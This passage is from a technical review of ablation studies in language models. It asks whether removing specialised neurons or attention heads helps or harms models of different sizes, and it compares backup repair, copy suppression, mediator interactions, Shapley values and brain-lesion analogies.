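| B, backup response | The net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks |
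| N, normalisation | The remaining change, which comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream |

This is the earlier formula, Δ = repair − loss, with the repair divided into R, B and N. It holds by definition because N includes whatever the other terms leave out. It shows where the contributions changed, but not why they changed.

### Gains in small models and losses in large ones

The ten strongest retrieval heads add 1.3 to 3.7 logits, depending on the model, so removing the same number of heads from every model would reduce the logits by different amounts. Gupta and colleagues therefore chose heads in each model whose removal took away about 0.86 logits on 1,000 trial prompts, weakening the last head instead of fully removing it where necessary. They then applied the same removals to 2,000 new prompts.

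| Model | D | R | B | N | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | +0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | +0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | +0.581 |

Removal raised the logit difference by 0.07, 0.23 and 0.03 in the three smaller models and lowered it by 0.48, 0.56 and 0.58 in the three larger ones. The effect changes sign between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, in the opposite direction to the Agent result.

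The gains are small, at most 5% of the intact models' logit difference of about 4 to 5, while the losses are 11% to 14%. The models also give the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on at least 99% of prompts, so, unlike in the Agent experiment, there is almost no room for more right answers.

At 410M, about two-thirds of the repair came from released suppression. At 1B and 1.4B, almost all of it came from other attention heads, and released suppression contributed nothing. The backup response then fell from 0.75 logits at 1.4B to 0.18 at 2.8B, the size at which removal started to hurt. The decline in released suppression can't explain this change of sign, because it had already happened between 410M and 1B.

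### Holding the other heads fixed

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether these responses preserved the answer. They repeated the removals, first holding the main backup heads at their original outputs, then holding the copy-suppression heads at theirs too.

| Model | Harm with normal responses | Backup heads held | Both groups held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
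| 1.4B | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

With both groups held fixed, removing the retrieval heads hurt performance at every model size. The heads were therefore useful even in the models that did better without them, and the gains came from other components overcompensating for the loss.

In the 1B model, the repair seemed to come almost entirely from backup heads, and a single head made up at least 90% of the positive response. Yet holding that head fixed added only 0.10 logits of harm, while also holding the copy-suppression heads fixed added another 0.94. One explanation is that the two responses can replace each other. If the backup head can't respond, the copy-suppression heads may reduce their suppression instead, which a breakdown of the response with no heads held fixed wouldn't show.

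The large models still have backups. At 12B, the net response from other attention heads was only 0.07 logits, but preventing 34 of them from responding raised the harm by 0.30 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.37). Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads respond helpfully while others cancel the benefit, but they haven't tested this.

### Less suppression to release

Removing part of a model can release suppression only if the model was applying it. In the 410M model, the copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit difference by about 1.1 logits, or 25% of its final value. In the 12B model, they lower it by only 0.2 logits, or 5%.

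Gupta and colleagues propose that in smaller models the preference for the right name first grows too large and is then corrected. They estimated the logit difference between the right name and the other name after each layer. In the four smaller models it peaked before the end and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. But the early peak disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead. The 2.8B model also has the early peak, yet it gets worse after the removal.

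The fall from 25% to 5% may also depend on the counting method, which used two copy-suppression heads in every model, although larger models have many more heads. If a larger model spreads its suppression over more than two heads, the count will miss some of it.

### How far the result extends

The trend in repair also appears in OPT, a family of models from Meta. Gupta and colleagues compared four OPT models, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, in cases where the removed component had contributed 0.5 logits. Released suppression again made up for less of the loss in the larger models. In the largest, the copy-suppression heads took away slightly more after the removal than before it.

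The change of sign is less certain. Gupta and colleagues also rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4-bit numbers, a common way to compress a model. The share of the heads' lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% to 91% between Pythia 410M and 12B, and from 41% to 98% between the smallest and largest OPT models. Rounding therefore hurt Pythia 410M, although removing the heads had slightly helped it. Removing the ten strongest heads also hurt that model, because the repair made up for only about 80% of the loss.

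So the small models gain only from a particular kind and amount of damage, while repair declines with model size under a wider range of conditions, though not all. When Gupta and colleagues removed half of the eligible heads, repair declined with size if that half included many of the strongest retrieval heads, but showed no steady trend if it was chosen at random.

The study's main stated limitations are that it tested one task with templated prompts and simulated compression instead of using the software that runs compressed models in practice. Also, its confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

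These results don't directly contradict the Agent results. Pythia 410M is the largest model in Griffiths and Musolesi's replications and the smallest in Gupta and colleagues' study, and removal had a slightly positive effect on it in both. The Agent losses appear in smaller models and the retrieval losses in larger ones.

### Specialised neurons in models up to 123 billion parameters

The largest models in this literature still depend heavily on specialised neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, the source of the earlier result on language neurons, covers 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers paired each question with a near-identical one that has a different answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They then scored every MLP neuron:

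attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron scores high if its activation differs between the two questions and the answer depends on it. For each task, the researchers replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons with those from the alternative question and measured accuracy on the other tasks.

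| Model | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 23.5 points | 3.8 points | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 24.0 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 26.4 | 2.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8 | 2.3 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 23.1 | 2.7 | 8.5 |

The loss shows no trend with model size. The two Mistral models lose almost the same amount as each other, although one is five times as large, and so do the two Qwen models.

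The researchers also varied the share of neurons they removed from Qwen2.5 32B. When they removed the top 0.05%, the loss within a domain was 12.9 times the loss in other domains (15.0 points against 1.2), but the ratio fell to 2.6 when they removed the top 5% (43.0 points against 16.6). The most important neurons are therefore also the most specialised, and a study that removes more neurons will find less specialisation.

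Much of the loss in accuracy came from the replacement values. Replacing the activations of language neurons in the same model with those from the alternative question lowered accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 8.5 for zeros and 6.2 for means. A larger loss is expected with the first method because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. But removal lowered accuracy in all four domains with all three methods.

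This is good evidence that specialised neurons don't generally become redundant in large models. It is weaker evidence against the Agent result, because the researchers used scores to choose neurons they predicted would help. That method would have excluded neurons that respond strongly to a task but harm performance.

They ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2, but only compared which neurons matter for each task and didn't remove any. Tasks in the same domain shared 2.7 times as many important neurons as tasks in different domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the six large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. GPT-2 can't do most of the reasoning tasks, so the separation between domains seems to develop along with the ability to solve them.

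### Units chosen by their response to language

A study that chose units by what they respond to would be a closer comparison with the Agent study. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) chose units this way in *The LLM Language Network*, using a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, and selected the units whose activation was most reliably higher on the sentences.

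The study covered ten models, from the two largest GPT-2 models to Llama 2 13B. Removing the top 0.125% of units lowered scores on three sets of language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, while removing an equal number of random units lowered them by 0.1. With the top 1% removed, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with random units removed it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog".

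The losses appeared in all ten models, so units chosen only by their response can still be important at 13 billion parameters. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't compare models of different sizes within the same family, and they note that specialisation could look different in models with 70 billion parameters.

The units AlKhamissi and colleagues removed are also coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Each one carries the output of many components, which may be why the damage was so general. They write that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words, whereas removing language neurons in the study of 46 tasks lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point.

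The same approach worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that respond more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic, and for units that respond to stories about false beliefs. Removing the arithmetic units caused the expected losses on difficult mathematics in only three of ten models, and removing the false-belief units caused the expected losses on a corresponding test in four. The three models affected by removing arithmetic units included both Llama 2 13B and the much smaller Phi-3.5 Mini, so size doesn't explain which models were affected.

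### Semantic roles in a few components

Griffiths and Musolesi argue that larger models spread role information more widely, but Aljaafari and colleagues found compact circuits, which suggests that a few components process most of it. Aljaafari and colleagues gave the models pairs of prompts. In one pair, "The courier delivered the package to the" should be followed by a goal like "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the" by an instrument like "truck". They then estimated how much each connection between components affected the prediction.

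Their main result is that at most 28 components carry 89% to 92% of the influence. The table shows how many components account for 90% of it for the four roles they report in most detail.

| Model | Components needed | Heads and MLP blocks in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 13 to 15 | 30 |
| Pythia 410M | 20 to 24 | 408 |
| Pythia 1B | 19 to 21 | 144 |

Aljaafari and colleagues found that the important components are a much smaller share of the two larger models than of the smallest one. This seems to contradict Griffiths and Musolesi, but these figures describe influence only within a small circuit, because they kept just the 200 strongest connections in every model before calculating the percentages. If a larger model had thousands of weak connections that mattered together, the method would leave them out.

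Aljaafari and colleagues also found that Pythia 1B shares more of its most important components with a Llama model of similar size (51%) than Pythia models of different sizes share with each other (24% to 42%).

Even these figures may overstate how much the models have in common. The calculation appears to count two components as the same if they have the same layer and head numbers. Head numbers are arbitrary, because swapping two heads within a layer doesn't change what a model does. MLP blocks match more easily, since each layer has only one. With 30 components from each model, an overlap of 42% means about 18 matches. Pythia 1B has 16 MLP blocks, and the circuits also include the input and the output, so these alone could account for all 18. Comparing what the matching components do would be a better test of whether a mechanism persists across model sizes.

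### Effects that fade with size

The clearest parallel to the fading Agent effect comes from attention heads that help to identify the sense of an ambiguous word. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) measured how far apart a model's vectors for the same word were in two phrases, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They then tested how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for Pythia 14M (R² = 0.15) and 52% for Pythia 410M (R² = 0.52).

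They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it, and zeroed the weights that direct each head's attention. After this change, a head still moves information between tokens but can no longer choose tokens by their content. In Pythia 14M, this lowered R² by about 0.03 more than the same change to control heads, a difference of about a fifth of the intact score. In Pythia 410M, the difference averaged only 0.001 across layers, and there was none in the layer that gave the best score.

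Rivière and Trott suggest that the heads in the larger model overlap in function, but the number of heads is a simpler explanation for much of the difference. Pythia 410M has 16 times as many heads as Pythia 14M (384 versus 24). If the effect of removing one head shrank in proportion, it would be 16 times smaller in the larger model. The measured effect is about 30 times smaller, so overlap may be needed to explain only the remaining factor of two.

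The heads in Pythia 410M were also more specialised. Several still attended to the informative word when it was further away or was a verb instead of an adjective, while the main heads in Pythia 14M mostly did not. A component can therefore become more specialised while the model depends on it less.

An earlier study of GPT-2, *Too Big to Fail* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), switched off attention heads to imitate the language of people with dementia. Larger models needed a disproportionately larger share of their heads switched off before their perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose by a similar amount. Removing a smaller share of the larger models can't explain this result, so it is better evidence of spare capacity than the disambiguation study.

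A missing effect in a larger model can also mean that researchers intervened in the wrong place. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes attempts to reduce toxic output by subtracting a signal at different points inside a model. Subtracting it from the input to the attention heads worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in a model with 8 billion parameters. Subtracting it from the output of the MLP blocks still worked in the larger model, reducing toxicity by 34%. If the researchers had tested only the place that worked best in GPT-2, they might have concluded that the larger model was resistant.

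### Comparing the trends

| Study | What was removed | Model sizes | Procedure | Score | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and Musolesi, custom models | Neurons that respond to Agents | 0.4M to 56.7M | Remove, then fine-tune | Score on Agent questions | Small losses become gains |
| Griffiths and Musolesi, GPT-2 and Pythia | Neurons that respond to Agents | 70M to 410M | Train, then zero | F1 on Agent questions | Loss fades |
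| Gupta and colleagues | Heads that raise the right name's logit | 410M to 12B | Zero, no retraining | Logit difference | Small gains become losses |
| *Modular Cognitive Architecture* | Neurons that help with a task | 24B to 123B | Swap in activations from another question | Accuracy | Large loss, no trend |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Units that respond to sentences | Up to 13B | Switch off, no retraining | Language tests | Loss in every model, trend not tested |
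| Aljaafari and colleagues | Mainly estimated effects of heads and MLP blocks | 14M to 1B | Gradient estimates | Probability of the right word | Influence stays concentrated |
| Rivière and Trott | Heads that attend to an informative word | 14M and 410M | Zero the attention weights | R² with human ratings | Loss almost disappears |
| Li, Sheng and colleagues | A growing share of heads | GPT-2 family | Switch off | Perplexity | Larger models tolerate more |

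The studies disagree partly because they held different things constant. The Agent replications and the disambiguation study removed similar numbers of components from small and large models, and found that the effect faded as models grew. The study of 46 tasks removed the same share of neurons from every model and found no trend with size. Gupta and colleagues removed the same contribution from each model and found that the harm grew with size.

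But this can't explain everything, because when Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from every model, the harm still grew with model size. About 20% of the loss reached the output at 410M (at most 0.7 logits), compared with about 71% at 12B (at least 0.9 logits). In the dementia study, larger models coped better even with a larger share removed. The tasks could account for this difference, since copying a name may depend on a few heads that are hard to replace, while predicting general text can draw on many sources of information.

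The replacement value can also change the direction of an effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one group of inputs works better on that group than on others. The circuit had this advantage in every Pythia model tested when the removed parts were replaced with resampled activations. When they were replaced with means, the advantage was no longer statistically significant in any model. When they were replaced with zeros, it was small in every model and reversed in Pythia 410M and 1B. Someone who used only zeros might have reported that the effect changes sign with model size, which the other two methods don't support.

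Whether removal causes a loss or a gain probably depends most on how researchers choose the components. If they choose components because they help, removing them should cause a loss, and a gain points to overcompensation. The result could go either way only in studies that choose components by what they respond to or attend to. Besides the Agent study, two studies in the table do this, and neither found a gain that grows with model size. AlKhamissi and colleagues found losses on language tests in every model, and Rivière and Trott found a loss that almost disappeared.

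The gain in Griffiths and Musolesi's largest custom model therefore has no close parallel in these studies. It is also the only result in the table from a model that was trained further after the removal, so fine-tuning is a more likely explanation than a general tendency for specialised neurons to become harmful.

Extending the Agent test to Pythia models larger than 410M would show which pattern the Agent neurons follow. The effect of removing them should stay near zero if larger models have more backups, turn clearly positive if the neurons become harmful, and turn negative again if repair declines as it did for the retrieval heads. The test should remove a fixed number of neurons in one run and a fixed share in another, since this choice alone could change the trend.

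## Whether an improvement after removal proves interference

Griffiths and Musolesi measured scores, while interference is a claim about what neurons do inside a model. To get from "removing Agent neurons helps larger models" to "specialised neurons interfere at scale", we need five premises:

1. Removing the Agent neurons really does raise the largest custom model's score.
2. The gain depends on removing these particular neurons.
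3. The gain reflects how the intact model works, and not the training that followed the removal.
4. The neurons' own contribution in the intact model was negative.
5. The models behave differently because they differ in size.

The argument needs all five, and each one requires different evidence.

### Whether the gain is real and specific

The main reasons to doubt the gain are that it amounts to 15 questions in one fine-tuning run and that the intact model it is compared with may have scored unusually low in its own run. The strongest evidence against this doubt is that fine-tuning the same model gave very stable scores on the full validation set.

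If Griffiths and Musolesi kept the five fine-tuned intact models from their main results, they could test much of this without more training by running those models on the 500 ablation questions. An average near 5% would mean the low baseline is genuine, and only the ablated runs would need repeating. An average near 10% would reduce the overall gain from removing the Agent neurons to about 1 point, down from 5.8.

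The second premise is doubtful because removing the Manner neurons helped almost as much. Griffiths and Musolesi can reply that random removals had almost no effect in GPT-2 and Pythia, but those neurons were removed after training. The deciding test is therefore to fine-tune with random neurons removed, and that control is missing. Scoring each removal on every role would also help. If the Agent neurons are special, removing them should raise Agent scores more than removing the Manner or Time neurons does.

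### Whether the gain describes the intact model

Fine-tuning changes these models a lot. Griffiths and Musolesi compared activations before and after fine-tuning using centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations match up to rotation and scaling. The similarity fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers, so a model's score after fine-tuning may be weak evidence of how the pre-trained model used its Agent neurons.

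The early layers stayed much the same. This gives the premise some support, because the Agent neurons in the 3.2-million-parameter model were mostly in the first two layers. They may therefore still respond to much the same things after fine-tuning, although the layers that use their output have changed.

Fine-tuning also helps the larger models more. Compared with training a question-answering part on frozen layers, it added 8.2 F1 points in the smallest custom model and 21.1 in the largest. Any trend with model size could therefore partly reflect how much the models learned after the removal.

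Griffiths and Musolesi could test this with the frozen versions they have already trained of all four custom models, again with five seeds each. Zeroing the Agent neurons in these versions, with no further training, would test the custom models in almost the same way as GPT-2 and Pythia. A gain in the largest model would support the premise, while a loss would suggest that the original gain came from fine-tuning.

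### Whether the neurons' own contribution was negative

The retrieval heads that Gupta and colleagues studied directly raised the correct name's logit, yet removing them from three Pythia models increased the logit difference. An improvement after removal therefore doesn't show that the removed components were pushing the model towards wrong answers.

An ablation compares the intact model with a model in which one part is missing and every later part may receive different input. The difference between their scores therefore does not measure what the missing part was doing in the intact model.

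Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express this mathematically. They ran the smallest GPT-2 on pairs of "Mary and John" prompts. The original prompt in each pair repeats one name. The other uses three different names, so the model has no repeated name to rule out. A component's activation can come from either prompt, and the rest of the model can run on either, which gives four scores.

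| | Component's activation from the original | Component's activation from the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model runs on the original | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ |
| Rest of the model runs on the partner | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ |

There are then two ways to measure what the component contributes:

loss from removing it = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀

gain from restoring it = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

The interaction is the first minus the second. It measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the three quantities the natural indirect effect, the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction.)

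The two measures can differ greatly. Restoring one of the name mover heads raised the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29, so the interaction was −2.28. The head can contribute a lot by itself, but the intact model performs almost as well without it. Some other heads, which help to detect the repeated name, had almost no effect when restored alone but mattered when removed, because they work through later heads.

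The interaction also has an exact formula when the score changes smoothly:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H is the average curvature of the score between the four runs. If the later layers responded linearly, H would be zero and the two measures would agree. Transformers are not linear, so the interaction can be large, especially when the replacement activation is far from the original.

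An interaction can change the sign of an ablation effect within a single model. Removing one backup head from the intact GPT-2 raised the logit difference by 0.36, but removing it after the name movers had been removed lowered the logit difference by 0.24. The 118 heads outside the known circuit show the opposite change. Removing them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was missing.

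Neither sign change involved training or a change in size. Similarly, Agent neurons could write the same information in a small model and a large one but have opposite effects because the models' other components differ.

The choice of measure could also affect a trend with size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by both measures on this task. The rank correlation was 0.51 in the smallest model but 0.15 in the next size up. With prompts that differed only by swapping the two names, the correlation in the smallest model was 0.92, so agreement also depends heavily on the prompts.

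Griffiths and Musolesi could reply that "net interfering" only means that the model does better without the neurons. A reliable gain after removal would then be enough to prove interference, but the term would only describe the gain without explaining it.

Testing the stronger claim requires the test for overshoot, which holds later components at their original outputs. Neurons in the first layers exert almost all their influence through later components, so for these neurons researchers should hold only the likely backups and suppressors fixed.

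### Brain damage that improves performance

Neuroscientists faced this problem before transformer researchers did. In 1996 the neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur reviewed cases of what he called paradoxical functional facilitation, in which damage to the nervous system had improved performance.

*Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* describes a study by Reverberi and colleagues in which 82% of patients with damage to the lateral frontal area solved a matchstick puzzle that required an unusual insight, compared with 43% of healthy people. This doesn't mean that the area is bad for thinking, since one explanation is that networks in the brain compete, and damage to one can help with tasks that suit another.

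Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, call an improvement after brain damage "enhancing" when patients do better than healthy people. In "restorative" cases, further damage brings an impaired ability back towards normal. The best-known example is the Sprague effect in cats, in which damage to the visual cortex impairs visual attention and further damage to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, reverses the impairment. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* describes a similar case in a person who neglected the left visual field after damage to the right side of the brain, until a later lesion on the left side reversed the neglect. The second lesion may have removed inhibition from the impaired system.

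The largest custom model may be more like a restorative case, because its intact score was already suspiciously low.

These cases also cast doubt on the usual ways of inferring what a brain region does. One of the most trusted is the double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs ability A but not B, while damage to another impairs B but not A. In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) simulated damage to the network linking the thalamus and the cortex. Every conventional type of inference, including the double dissociation, readily led to functions being assigned to the wrong structures. They argued that reliable inference requires knowing how the structures are connected, but that this knowledge is not enough.

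Removing one part at a time can mislead researchers even in a very small network. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. One of its output units stood for "no action". An input connection excited this unit, and a loop from the unit to itself suppressed it.

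| Connection removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither | Normal play |
| Loop | "No action" takes over and the score falls |
| Input | No particular change |
| Both | Play recovers |

If Fakhar and Hilgetag had removed the connections only one at a time, they would have found that the loop was vital and the input unimportant. They would have missed that the loop was needed only to control the input.

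Strictly, then, working out what a part contributes requires testing every combination of intact and damaged parts. This is rarely possible in people. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each side of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations. Their 148 stroke patients provided fewer than 80 patterns of damage per side, so the team had to predict the scores for the remaining combinations with a machine-learning model. Language models are much easier to study this way because researchers know all the connections and can remove any combination of parts.

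### Averaging a neuron's effect over many networks

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, combines all of these removals into one number. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used it to measure how much each neuron contributes to a network's score. In a network of n neurons, the value of neuron i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S and i) − V(S)] ÷ C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every subset S of the other neurons. V(S) is the score with only the neurons in S working, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Each bracket is the amount that neuron i adds to the score of one partial network. An ordinary ablation measures only the bracket in which all the other neurons are present.

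With just two components, the formula becomes

φ_A = ½[V(A and B) − V(B)] + ½[V(A) − V(neither)]

The table applies it to the earlier examples of harm, miscoordination and redundancy.

| Relationship | Change when A is removed | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is harmful | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| A and B are miscoordinated | +0.2 | +0.15 |
| A and B are redundant | 0 | +0.25 |

Removing A gives the same gain in the first two cases, but A's Shapley value is negative only if A is harmful by itself. In the third case, A gets credit for being able to do the job, although the intact model doesn't depend on A for it.

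A large network has too many subsets of neurons to test them all, so Ghorbani and Zou removed neurons in randomly sampled orders and averaged each neuron's effect. They replaced removed neurons with their mean outputs and did not retrain the network. Once a network performed too badly, they stopped removing neurons and counted all further effects as zero. In practice, their values therefore come from networks that still work reasonably well.

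They tested the method on image classifiers, treating each filter as a neuron. Removing the 20 highest-valued filters from the Inception-v3 network lowered its accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect.

They used negative values to repair a biased network that identified the gender of people in celebrity photographs with 98% accuracy but scored only 84.9% on a set of faces balanced by gender and race. Removing the filters with the most negative values for the balanced set raised accuracy on that set to 91.7%, and accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell slightly, so the filters that were harmful on the balanced set had been slightly useful on the photographs.

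A negative value for the Agent neurons would mean that adding them to a partial network lowers the Agent score on average. This would be better evidence of harm than one removal, because it wouldn't depend on a single arrangement of the other neurons.

A negative value would not show that removing the neurons from the intact model helps. In the Space Invaders network, the input to "no action" had a large negative value, but removing it alone made no particular difference. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the unit that sends this input as disruptive in the intact system, but their analysis suggests that the connection is harmful when the loop is missing. A negative value also wouldn't reveal the mechanism, since crosstalk and suppression could both produce one.

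Calculating a value for each neuron in a language model would take a lot of computation, but researchers could treat each role's neurons as one unit. Keeping or removing each of the four roles that Griffiths and Musolesi tested gives only 16 combinations. For each custom model, they have already measured five of these, the intact model and the four with a single role removed. Testing all 16 on frozen models would need no further training.

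### Whether size caused the difference

The four custom models all learned from the same 103 million tokens, so the larger ones also had much less text per parameter.

| Custom model | Tokens per parameter | Role information late in pre-training | Agent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4M | About 260 | Stable | −2.9 |
| 3.2M | 32 | Still rising slowly | −1.9 |
| 18.9M | 5.4 | Stable | +1.9 |
| 56.7M | 1.8 | Not converged | +14.4 |

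The two models that lost points after the removal were trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb, and the two that gained were trained on fewer. The split at 20 is partly luck, because it disappears if we count the embedding parameters too. But with either count, the larger the model, the less text it had per parameter, so we can't tell from these four models whether size or text per parameter turned the loss into a gain.

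The larger models also saw the same text more often. An epoch contained 200,000 samples for the smallest model and 1.5 million for the largest, so the largest had more opportunity to memorise particular articles. Griffiths and Musolesi halved the learning rate for fine-tuning between the 3.2- and 18.9-million-parameter models, which is also where the effect of removal changes sign.

Choosing the neurons separately in each model adds another difference between the models. The same limit of 20 neurons per layer is a smaller share of a larger model's neurons, and the neurons classed as Agent-selective may not have the same function at every size.

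Incomplete training could matter even if size had no effect, because the balance between helpful and suppressive components changes as a model learns. Gupta and colleagues measured copy suppression at several points during the training of four Pythia models and found that it grew stronger in some periods and levelled off or declined in others. The effect of ablating a component could therefore also change during training.

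Griffiths and Musolesi's best reply is that the Agent effect also fades in GPT-2 and Pythia, which were trained on far more text. Pythia is an especially good test because every model in the family learned from the same text in the same order, so differences in the text can't explain the trend. But removing the neurons only does less harm in the larger Pythia models, and doesn't improve them.

Even Pythia doesn't completely separate size from training. All its models saw about 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 per parameter for Pythia 70M and 730 for Pythia 410M. A saved checkpoint of Pythia 70M from about a sixth of the way through training had also seen about 730 tokens per parameter. If removing the Agent neurons from that checkpoint already caused a large loss, the difference between the two models would be more likely to come from size.

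For the custom models, a test requiring little compute would be to train the 3.2-million-parameter model on only about 6 million tokens, so that it has the same 1.8 tokens per parameter as the largest. If removing its Agent neurons then raised its score, a shortage of training text could produce the gain even in a small model.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts in five tests. In the random-neuron test and the many-seed test, researchers would fine-tune after the removal, as in the original experiment. In the other three, they would use a finished model with no further training. Graded removal means multiplying the Agent neurons' activations by different amounts, such as 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.

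| Explanation | Random neurons | Many seeds | Joint removal with another group | Responding components held fixed | Graded removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Same average as Agent neurons | Gain disappears | No consistent pattern | No consistent effect | No trend |
| Regularisation | Similar gain if they disrupt training as much | Gain remains | No particular pattern | Loss or no effect | Weakening the neurons doesn't help |
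| Redundancy | Little effect | No average gain unless repair overshoots | More harm than the separate removals added together | Loss appears | Little change |
| Crosstalk | Little effect | Gain remains | Separate gains roughly add up | Gain remains | Partial removal can work best |
| Suppression | Little effect | Gain remains | Gain shrinks or reverses without the components they oppose | Gain remains | Right answer's logit rises steadily as the neurons weaken |
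| Miscoordination | Little effect | Gain remains | Removing both partners is worse than removing either | Gain remains | Weakening the neurons helps only if their partner is active |

Comparing the result with the removal of random neurons and repeating the runs can rule out noise and make regularisation a less likely explanation, but these checks can't show whether the cause is crosstalk, suppression or miscoordination. Joint and graded removal are better for distinguishing between those three.

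If the cause is crosstalk, as in the earlier example of a neuron that adds 0.3 to the right answer and sometimes 0.9 to a wrong one, halving the neuron's activation should correct the same answers as deleting it without breaking any others. The wrong answer would no longer score highest, and the right answer would keep enough support.

GPT-2 provides an example of what suppression predicts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing one of the heads that oppose the right name raised the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model. Once they had removed the name movers, removing the same head lowered the difference by 0.27, so the head was harmful only while there was a strong signal for it to oppose.

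Graded removal can also show whether later components respond suddenly or in proportion, as in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments. Doubling the neurons' activations is useful too, because neurons that cause errors should usually then cause more, as with Li and colleagues' "bad" neurons.

These predictions assume that the Agent neurons are all of one kind, but there could be several kinds. If half caused crosstalk and the rest were redundant, a test on the whole group would give a mixture of the two patterns. Researchers should therefore repeat the tests on smaller groups, such as the Agent neurons in each layer.
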